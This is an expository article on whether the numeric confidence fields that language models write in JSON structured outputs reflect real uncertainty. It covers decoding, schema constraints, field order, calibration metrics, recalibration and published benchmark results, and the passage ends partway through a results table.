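# Numeric confidence fields in language model structured outputs, and whether they track real uncertainty

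## What a confidence field is and how a model fills it in

A confidence field is a place in a language model's structured output where the model writes a number for how likely some value is to be correct. Structured output is text in a fixed format, usually JSON, which pairs named fields with values. Developers often use language models to turn loose documents into database records. A language model generates text one small piece at a time and by default answers in prose, which other software handles badly, so developers ask for structured output instead. They write a schema in advance that lists the fields, including any confidence field, and the type of value each one holds.

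Take a small invoice, invented for illustration. It shows the name Harlow Paper, the date 03/04/2026 and the line "Total due $1,480.00", with no address and no currency code. A developer asks for four fields with a confidence for each, and the model returns this record:

```json
{
  "vendor":       {"value": "Harlow Paper", "confidence": 0.98},
  "invoice_date": {"value": "2026-03-04",   "confidence": 0.92},
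  "total":        {"value": 1480.00,        "confidence": 0.97},
  "currency":     {"value": "USD",          "confidence": 0.95}
}
```

At face value, the 0.92 beside the date means that about 92 of every 100 dates with that score are right (calibration). On a weaker reading, it means only that wrong values tend to get lower scores than right ones (discrimination). The date and currency in this record are both ambiguous, so the scores have real uncertainty to reflect. Americans read 03/04/2026 as 4 March, while most Europeans read it as 3 April, and the dollar sign could equally come from a Canadian or Australian seller.

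People add the field to decide which values a human should check. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) write that a team typically builds a promising prototype, then finds that sporadic errors make its output unreliable at scale. With a good score for each record, they write, the team handles 1 to 5% of cases by hand and automates the rest. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which makes a tool for such scoring, so that range is better read as a vendor's account of its customers than as a measured result. They add that one score per record isn't enough, because some records have more than 20 fields and a reviewer needs to know which ones to check. For the Harlow invoice, a rule that accepts every value scored 0.95 or above would send the date to a person and accept the other three values, including the currency, which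 would be wrong if Harlow Paper bills in Canadian dollars.

Cleanlab's own example is also an invoice. The model returned the nonexistent date 2024-02-31 and a total of 1530.50 where the text had $1,530.00. Cleanlab's tool scored those two fields 0.03 and 0.16, and scored the vendor and the currency 0.99 and 0.98. But the tool gets its scores from five more model calls, made after the record is complete. A confidence field adds only a few tokens to the record itself, which is most of its appeal.

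### How the model writes the record

The software first cuts all text into tokens, which are word pieces, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Harlow" may be one token or two. Many models give each digit its own token, though some treat the "92" in "0.92" as a single token.

The network then takes in the prompt (the instructions and the invoice) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these powers over all tokens. A decoding routine then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one drawn according to the probabilities (sampling). The software appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the routine picks a special token that marks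 the end.

Each token therefore depends on everything before it. For a prompt x and an output of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the probability of the whole output is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the output so far ends with the opening quotation mark of the vendor's name. The invoice in the prompt contains "Harlow", so the network gives the first token of that word a very high probability, say 0.97, and the routine picks it. About thirty or forty tokens later, the output includes the date and the key "confidence", and ends with the characters "0.". The same network runs on this longer text and again gives every token a probability. With made-up figures, "9" might get 0.86 and "8" might get 0.10, and the routine picks "9". The next run might give 0.45 to "5", 0.25 to "2" and 0.20 to "8". The routine randomly draws "2", so the field holds 0.92.

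Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) make the same point about a written "95" in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, noting that each digit has its own probability distribution and that the second digit's distribution depends on the first digit. The 0.92 is text that the model generated, and the 0.25 is the probability that the network gave to the digit "2" at that position in the text. That probability concerns the wording of the number and has no direct bearing on whether the invoice dates from 4 March. A second run on the same invoice could easily produce the same date with 0.95 beside it.

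None of these steps computes an error rate. To measure one for invoice dates, someone would have to collect earlier invoices, compare the model's dates with the correct ones, and count the mismatches. The decoding routine does none of this, and it fills in a "confidence" key by the same procedure it uses for every other key.

The number may still be informative. The model generates the vendor's name in the same decoding loop, and the name is usually right because training has shaped the network to copy names from documents. Training could also have shaped it to write lower numbers after doubtful values. We have to measure whether it has, and how well, because we can't tell from the mechanics of decoding.

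### What the schema guarantees

A model that is simply asked for JSON sometimes returns broken JSON, so the large providers now add constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure using a schema with a single number. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define valid strings. Before the model generates each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows and sets the probability of all others to 0. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but not partway through the key that follows. By OpenAI's own figures, training alone brought its model at the time to 93% on a test of complex schemas, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%.

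Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, a comparison of six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas, give the loop in pseudocode. On each turn the program

1. updates its place in the grammar,
2. computes the mask of allowed tokens,
3. runs the network on the prompt plus the output so far,
4. applies the mask to the network's scores,
5. picks a token, and
6. stops if that token marks the end, or else appends it.

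The mask adds a filter to ordinary decoding and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, which matters if those probabilities are used as a confidence score. Where the schema allows only one continuation, as in the middle of the key "confidence", the program can insert the tokens without running the network for each one. Guidance, one system in the comparison, does this. On schemas for function calls, it needed a median of 6.4 milliseconds per output token, against 15.4 for the same model without constraints. The model therefore may not choose the word "confidence" in the record, but it does choose the digits that follow.

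According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, the method produces valid JSON with the right type in each field and no missing required fields. OpenAI notes two exceptions: the model may refuse on safety grounds, or the output may hit the length limit before it is complete. Except in these cases, the Harlow record will always have a number in each confidence field.

Only some providers can require that number to lie between 0 and 1. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, a schema can set a minimum and maximum for a number, though fine-tuned models do not support this. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces the same limits for Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical constraints as unsupported for Claude, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes helper code that removes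 the minimum and maximum from a schema before sending it. With Claude models, a confidence of 92 or 1.3 would pass as a valid number, and the developer's own code has to catch it.

A range limit helps with such slips but doesn't ensure that the number is meaningful. If the date in the record is wrong, a confidence of 0.92 fits the schema as well as 0.12 does. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the model may still make mistakes within the values, which include the confidence. The schema can even contribute to errors, because the model has to put something in a required field. OpenAI's current guide requires developers to mark every field as required, and cautions that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases. A developer can also allow a field to be null, so that the model can return null for the currency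 when the invoice has no currency code.

A developer on OpenAI's forum seems to have run into this. The post, *Structured Output Confidence Score*, describes a schema with a number called confidenceScore for each object in a list, with the description "Your confidence (0-100) that this load data is correct". The scores came back far too high, and the model sometimes returned 100 when the input was gibberish. This is an anecdote, and the post does not name the model, show the inputs or count how often it happened, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. It does illustrate that a score can satisfy the schema without reflecting whether the data is correct, since the schema only ensured that the model returned a number.

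### What the order of the fields implies

Because the loop only appends, a number can depend only on the text before it. In the Harlow record, each confidence comes after its value, so the date is already in the output when the network produces the digits of 0.92. The number therefore cannot influence the date or remove it. If the network had produced 0.30 instead, the record would still contain 2026-03-04, with 0.30 next to it.

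If the confidence field comes first, the 0.92 concerns a date that the model has not yet written. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a paper on confidence in models that reason at length before answering, writes the two cases as different probabilities. Here c = 1 means a correct answer, x is the prompt, z is the reasoning text and ŷ is the answer. A confidence given before the reasoning and answer estimates P(c = 1 | x), the chance that the model will get this question right. A confidence given after them estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), the chance that this particular answer is right.

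The best confidence value can depend on whether the field comes before or after the date. Suppose Harlow Paper is an American firm, so 4 March is correct, and the model would write 2026-03-04 in seven runs out of ten and 2026-04-03 in the other three. The text before the date is the same in every run, so the best value for a field placed there is always 0.7. A field placed after the date can take into account which date the model wrote, so the best value is high for 4 March and low for 3 April if the model has some ability to tell the right date from the wrong one. Without that ability, the later position has no advantage.

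If the confidence comes first, the model also has it in context when it writes the date, so the confidence can in principle change the date. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tests JSON with the confidence before the label and JSON with the confidence after it as separate methods.

A confidence comes "before" a value only if it precedes the value's first appearance anywhere in the output. Many schemas begin with a reasoning field, and if that field contains "the date is 4 March", a later confidence can depend on the date even when it precedes the date's own field. Order also matters across fields. The vendor's 0.98 comes before the total, so it cannot reflect any trouble with the total. The currency comes last, so its value can depend on everything above it, including the 0.92. A developer who wants each confidence to reflect the whole record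 would have to put all four confidences at the end.

Developers have not always controlled this order. OpenAI's models write the fields in the order of the schema. According to documentation quoted in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, Google's interface used to sort fields alphabetically by default. "Confidence" comes before "value" in the alphabet, so a developer who put the value first in the schema would still have received a confidence number written before the value it described. Models from Gemini 2.5 onward keep the schema's order.

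### Other scores for the same value

The number in the record is one of three common measures of confidence. Written confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the number the model writes in its output, here 0.92. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of the value itself, here 2026-03-04, when generating them. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated runs on the same input that give the same value, here seven in ten.

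For the second and third scores, a program calculates the number instead of the model writing it. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system that does this when reading players' jersey numbers from images. Once the record is complete, the software runs the network over the text again, collects the probability of each token and takes the geometric mean for each field. This adds about a tenth to the generation time. The result isn't an error rate either, and the three scores for the Harlow date could easily be 0.92, 0.61 and 0.7.

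## Three things it can mean for a number to track uncertainty

Suppose the Harlow date comes with scores of 0.92, 0.61 and 0.7. Which score is best depends on what the number should match. Calibration and discrimination both depend on which dates are right. Under a third standard, which researchers call faithfulness, the score should match how often the model would write the same date over many runs. This standard concerns only the model's own behaviour, so a faithful score can accompany a wrong date. A score can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

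### Matching the error rate

A score is calibrated if, among all values with confidence p, a share p are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p that the model writes.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that this is a property of a population. The single Harlow date is either right or wrong, and neither outcome would show that 0.92 was the correct number for it.

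Papers usually summarise the result as expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts the values into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

Here bin m holds nₘ of the N values. A perfect ECE is 0. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap, an ECE of 0.1 could come from numbers that are too high or too low.

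The Brier score needs no bins. With pᵢ for the confidence of value i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the value is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is again better. Suppose a value has a chance q of being right and the model writes p beside it. The expected squared error is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Writing the true chance therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a "proper scoring rule". ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by writing its overall accuracy beside every answer.

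Both measures also depend on someone marking the values correctly. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and scored the answers by automatic matching. They checked every apparent error by hand, corrected the marks on answers that were actually right, and dropped one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.91 for one model and from 0.88 to 0.92 for the other. When a correct, high-confidence answer is marked wrong, it looks the same as overconfidence. This would also happen with invoices if the checker rejected 1480 because the reference had "$1,480.00".

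### Ranking wrong values below right ones

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC. Pick one correct value and one wrong value at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the confidence of the correct value and p⁻ that of the wrong one. Only the order matters. If a model raised all its numbers by the same amount, its AUROC would stay the same.

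The measures can diverge widely. In a hypothetical example, two models each extract 100 values from a batch of invoices, and each gets 80 right.

Model A writes 0.80 beside every value. All 100 values fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is 0. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Each correct value adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16.

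Model B writes 0.99 beside each correct value and 0.95 beside each wrong one. Every correct value outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0. Its mean confidence is (80 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.982, which is 0.182 above its accuracy. Its Brier score is (80 × 0.01² + 20 × 0.95²) / 100, or about 0.181.

| Confidence written | ECE (one bin) | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.80 beside every value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
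| B: 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if wrong | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.181 |

Model A has the better ECE and Brier score, but its numbers can't help decide which values a person should check, because any threshold sends the reviewer either all 100 values or none. With model B, a threshold of 0.97 sends exactly the 20 wrong values. The developer has to find that threshold, though, because the 0.95 rule from the Harlow example would accept all 100.

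Model B's ECE also depends on the bins. Ten equal bins put 0.95 and 0.99 in the same bin and give an ECE of 0.182. Finer bins that separate them give 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such choices can change which method ranks higher, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

Lin and colleagues also describe an older result that explains why model B loses on the Brier score. The score splits into three parts:

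Brier = reliability − resolution + base rate

Reliability is the mean squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Resolution measures how far the accuracies at the different levels lie from the overall accuracy. The base-rate term depends only on how many values are right, and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.16, and Model B scores 0.181 − 0.16 + 0.16. All of Model B's error comes from the reliability term, which a simple correction can remove, but no correction to the numbers can give Model A any resolution.

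### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each confidence with a new one, using a rule learned from labelled data (values that someone has already marked right or wrong).

Temperature scaling has a single setting, T. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) gives the version for a single probability:

new p = σ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / T ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

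The program converts p to log odds, divides by T and converts back. A T above 1 moves numbers towards 0.5. With T = 3, model B's 0.99 becomes 0.82 and its 0.95 becomes 0.73. The average confidence is now 0.80, which equals the accuracy, and AUROC is still 1.0. But the wrong values still have a confidence of 0.73, because no positive T can move a number from above 0.5 to below it. A confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log odds, so it stays at 1 whatever T is.

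Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled data. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the values by confidence, finds the share correct at each level, and merges neighbouring levels wherever the higher confidence level has the lower share correct. Model B's levels need no merging, so 0.95 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 1.

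A messier model might write 0.90 beside 20 values, of which 14 are right; 0.95 beside 30, of which 18 are right; and 0.99 beside 50, of which 48 are right. The shares of right values are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.96. The first two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges those groups. Together they have 32 right out of 50, so it maps both 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.64. It maps 0.99 to 0.96. On these 100 values, ECE falls from 0.16 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.178 to 0.134.

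New invoices would probably show a smaller gain. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports that isotonic regression tends to overfit small calibration sets. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, reports that the method can assign exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale. This happened with model B, and 20 wrong values are weak evidence for treating every future 0.95 as certainly wrong.

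Both methods use monotone maps, which never place a value below one that it used to outrank and add no information about which values are wrong. They can therefore repair calibration without improving the ranking. Model A stays at AUROC 0.5, since a map can only turn its one number into another number. Isotonic regression can still raise AUROC slightly when it merges two levels, because a tied pair counts as half and a pair in the wrong order counts as zero. In the messier example, AUROC rises from 0.731 to 0.75 on the labelled data. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that this effect can do no more than smooth out the dents in the original ROC curve.

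*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) describes accurate probabilities as an accurate ranking plus the right transformation of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because AUROC doesn't measure whether the numbers mean anything. That is true for a team that has no labelled data and must use the numbers as they are. But a team with a few hundred checked invoices can correct the numbers afterwards, so a low AUROC is a bigger problem for them than a high ECE. Similarly, Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to improve the calibration of token-probability scores for classification while preserving their discrimination, though they did not test this.

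### Reporting the model's own answers

Faithfulness compares the number with the model's answer distribution, which is how often the model would give each distinct value if someone ran it many times. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) finds that even reasoning models struggle to report this distribution unaided. In the Harlow example, the distribution is 70% for 4 March and 30% for 3 April, so the faithful number beside 2026-03-04 is 0.7, whatever the true date is.

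*MetaFaith* (2025) gives a common formula, which averages over the N statements in a response:

F = 1 − (1/N) · Σₙ |expressed confidenceₙ − intrinsic confidenceₙ|

That paper infers expressed confidence from wording such as "possibly". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also allows stated numbers. If we use sampling agreement as the measure of intrinsic confidence, the 0.92 beside the Harlow date scores 1 − |0.92 − 0.7| = 0.78.

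Now suppose that Harlow Paper is a European firm and the model writes 2026-03-04 in every run. Its answer distribution has one value with probability 1, so a confidence of 1.0 reports that distribution correctly and gets the top faithfulness score. But the date is wrong, so a confidence of 1.0 adds the maximum of 1 to the Brier sum. Suppose the model also gives the same answer in every run for each of 100 dates, and 80 of those answers are right. A confidence of 1.0 on all of them gives perfect faithfulness and an ECE of 0.2. Recalibrating each 1.0 to 0.80 brings ECE to 0 but lowers faithfulness to 0.8.

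Models do repeat their errors like this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 further samples for each question that a model got wrong, and counted the cases in which all 15 matched the original wrong answer. Across nine models of different sizes, the number of these errors held steady or rose with size, while other errors became much rarer. Meyer and colleagues also found repeated errors in newer models. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Those counts are too small to show much about how common the problem is.

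Reasoning seems to make models repeat the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, but a faithful report would give less warning of the errors that remained.

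Anyone can check faithfulness by running the model repeatedly, but checking calibration requires knowing the correct dates. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a target between the two, in which the model's number should equal the share of its repeated answers to the same question that are correct. The paper notes that the model can't work out this share from its own outputs, because judging correctness requires outside information. For the European Harlow invoice, this target is 0 and the faithful number is 1.0.

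Some papers use "faithful" differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for instance, calls a confidence faithful when it fits the outcome of the individual case, so faithfulness again depends on correctness.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous input

The uncertainty over the Harlow date comes from the document. A careful accountant who saw only that page would also be unsure whether the date was 4 March or 3 April. Suppose another invoice has a VAT number that begins with EL, and the schema asks for the seller's country. EL is the prefix for Greek VAT numbers, so anyone who knows the code can tell the country from the page. A model that has not learned the code might write Greece in seven runs out of ten and Estonia in the rest. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguous input aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic.

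Both fields could carry a well-calibrated 0.7, and ECE, the Brier score and AUROC would not distinguish them, but the remedies differ. Lin and colleagues recommend a clarifying question where the request is ambiguous, and a search or a handover where a fact is missing. The software could find the country by looking up the prefix. A human reviewer could resolve the date only with something besides the page, such as Harlow's address or an earlier invoice. Including the address in the prompt would remove the ambiguity, so the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what counts as the input.

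There is a formal way to separate them. Imagine many models whose weights θ differ but fit the training data about equally well. The uncertainty of their averaged prediction for an input x then splits in two:

H( average of p(y | x, θ) ) = average of H( p(y | x, θ) ) + I(y; θ | x)

H is entropy, a measure of spread. I is mutual information, which here measures how much the models disagree. Suppose every model gives 50% to 4 March and 50% to 3 April. The average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the whole bit is in the first term, which represents ambiguity. If instead half the models give 100% to Greece and the other half give 100% to Estonia, the average is still 50/50. But each model's own entropy is 0, so the whole bit is in the second term, which represents missing knowledge.

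A developer has only one of these models. With a single set of weights, the second term is always zero, so the formula counts all uncertainty as ambiguity, including uncertainty about a country code that the model never learned. Lin and colleagues add that the split depends on which family of models one imagines. They also cite work in which small classifiers used a network's internal values to distinguish unanswerable questions from ones that a larger model can answer. The network may therefore hold information about the difference that its answers don't reveal.

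Most studies of language model confidence use question answering, where, as Cook and Song observe, uncertainty comes mainly from missing knowledge. In classification, it comes more often from the difficulty of assigning a label to the text. Data extraction is probably closer to classification, since the answer is usually somewhere in the document. Results from trivia questions are therefore weaker evidence about extracting invoice dates than they may seem.

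### What "real uncertainty" could refer to

The Harlow date has no single error rate, because the rate depends on which group of dates it is measured over. As a made-up example, the model might be right on 97% of all invoice dates, 85% of ambiguous dates (those where the day and the month are both 12 or lower), and 99% of dates from American suppliers. If Harlow Paper is American, its date belongs to all three groups. The definition of calibration doesn't specify which group to use, and a score that is calibrated over all invoices can be badly off for ambiguous dates.

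The answer distribution has a similar problem, because the share of runs that give 4 March depends on the prompt's wording and on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's choices are. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) accordingly calls its measure of internal confidence an "estimator-dependent proxy". A reasonable estimate of the chance also depends on what someone knows. A stranger who has only the page might put it at 0.5, while Harlow's bookkeeper, who knows the date, would say 0 or 1.

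Different ways of asking the model for its confidence also produce different values. Meyer and colleagues found that the confidence DeepSeek Flash wrote along with its answers nearly matched its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.03. When they asked it in a second call how likely the same answers were to be true, its average estimate was 0.78, while its accuracy was 0.91. They conclude that such methods are not "interchangeable measurements of one latent quantity".

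## The number the model writes

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study of written confidence, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state the probability that its answer was correct. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues then found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that a prompt could be enough without this training. Chat models tuned with human feedback wrote probabilities that were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to the answers themselves. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, found that models were overconfident and that their numbers ranked answers poorly. According to Burleigh's *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), AUROC in the Xiong study rose from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4.

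Newer models still write confidence numbers that are much too high on hard tasks, but some now rank their answers much better.

### A few round numbers

A confidence field that takes whole numbers from 0 to 100 allows 101 values, but models use only a handful. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses. Thresholds are therefore coarser than they look. If a model writes only 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 beside its dates, a minimum of 0.91 accepts the same dates as a minimum of 0.95.

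Dai and Wang also varied the scale and found that 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100, as measured by meta-d′, which psychologists use for human confidence ratings. Compressing the ends of the range made the ratings worse. The models still tended to write round numbers even on irregular ranges, which suggests that part of the pattern is a writing habit that has little to do with the question.

In small models, most of the numbers are near the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. The prompt told them to answer and then state their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the numbers were 95 or higher, and this share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Two models never went below 50 in more than 500 answers. Yet five of the seven got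 only 59% to 76% of the questions right. A second paper, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), reports a ceiling rate of 97.7% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

The seven models still scored between 0.527 and 0.683 on AUROC. Cacioli points out that this ranking depends on the few answers below the ceiling, usually 3% to 13% of the total. A threshold can't separate the rest, because they all have practically the same number. Recalibration can't separate them either, just as it couldn't for the model that wrote 0.80 beside every value.

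Replacing the percentage with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", caused five of the models to stop answering the questions properly, and their accuracy fell below 5%. Cacioli blames the particular prompt and doesn't claim that small models are incapable of graded confidence. The experiment used one short numeric prompt with greedy decoding, and a more detailed prompt might have produced a wider spread.

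Larger models differ in how they use the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models answering questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 distinguished more between its answers. The audited models were right far less often than their numbers implied.

### Calibration on very hard questions

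Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects. Its standard prompt requires a confidence value in a fixed slot of the response, which is close to a confidence field. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results that Scale AI, a data company, posted by 18 February 2026. The last column in the table is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
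|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The sum of a model's accuracy and its calibration error is the highest its average confidence could have been, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. The sum is close to the true average if nearly all the error is overconfidence. Nova Pro was right on 4% of questions and, on that assumption, wrote about 84 on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 46% and wrote about 96. Gemini's calibration error is 30 points lower because it got more questions right, and its numbers were probably no more cautious than Nova Pro's.

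Some of the measured error comes from the benchmark itself. The same article describes an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and tested models again. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and the calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. But 49 points on the full set is still a very large error.

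The benchmark is also an extreme case. A model that writes about 95 on every task will be nearly right where it gets 95% of answers correct and about 50 points too high where it gets 45%. Meyer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 for DeepSeek Flash on trivia, where its accuracy was 0.91. A low calibration error on an easy task may therefore show little about how the model's confidence changes with difficulty.

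Calibration shows some sign of improving. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares stated confidence with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and AI-made portraits. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, and Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with a mean confidence of 87.5 and an accuracy of 58.3%. The best models tested in July were nearly calibrated on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of only 0.1 points between confidence and accuracy. The July models' confidence was also higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, by up to 12.4 points, compared with 7.8 for the best June model. But GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its confidence values above 90 in the question-answering audit, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

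### One answer, several scores

The method used to measure confidence can change the score even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this on five open models and four question-answering datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. They then kept each answer, its written confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and varied how they measured the answer's token probability.

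To do this, they placed the answer after different pieces of text and took the geometric mean of its token probabilities. After the bare question, the average was 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was 0.732. The order of the answers changed as well:

| Score for the same answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
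| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

Written confidence therefore beats token probability in one comparison and loses in the other. Under ECE, changing the text moved the gap between the two scores by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304 that Kim and Kang set out to measure. The ranking of the two scores clearly reversed in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE, and in 8 under AUROC. A similar shift appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

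The instruction to give only a short guess caused most of the effect on ranking, while the request for a probability had little effect. Earlier claims that written numbers are better or worse than token probabilities are therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt. Kim and Kang's advice implies that a team scoring its own structured output should read token probabilities under the prompt that produced the record.

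Marking answers correct only when they exactly matched the reference lowered accuracy by about 11 points. It also changed the ECE gap by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the original prompt.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kang tested how the written number changed with the answer. They put an answer of their choice where the model's guess would go and let the model write only the probability, without telling it who had written the answer. When they gave a model its own answer back, its confidence changed by at most 0.022 on average in any combination, so the procedure itself had little effect on the number.

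Confidence did depend on how a correct answer was written. TriviaQA, one of the datasets, lists several accepted forms of each answer, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". The main reference form got 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list. It was also closer to how the models write, matching the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, against 18% for the alternative. A schema that forces a value into an unusual format might therefore lower the confidence reported for it without making the value less accurate. This extrapolates from trivia answers, and the effect on something like an invoice date could be smaller.

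Correctness affected confidence less than spelling did. A correct reference answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 22% of pairs the correct answer got the lower number, and in 46% the two numbers were equal. Absurd answers did get low confidence, averaging 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question.

When a model had got a question wrong, it also gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The model wasn't told whose answer it was rating, so whatever led it to produce the answer may simply have led it to rate that answer highly too. Either way, asking the same model to rate a finished record gives limited protection against its own errors. If the values come from another system, Kim and Kang recommend calibrating the check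 on that system's values.

### Before or after the answer

A number written after a value can depend on the value, and Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measures how much this helps. Seven models worked on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, then solved it in a second call, and finally estimated the chance that its answer was right. These are the results for the two commercial models:

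| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
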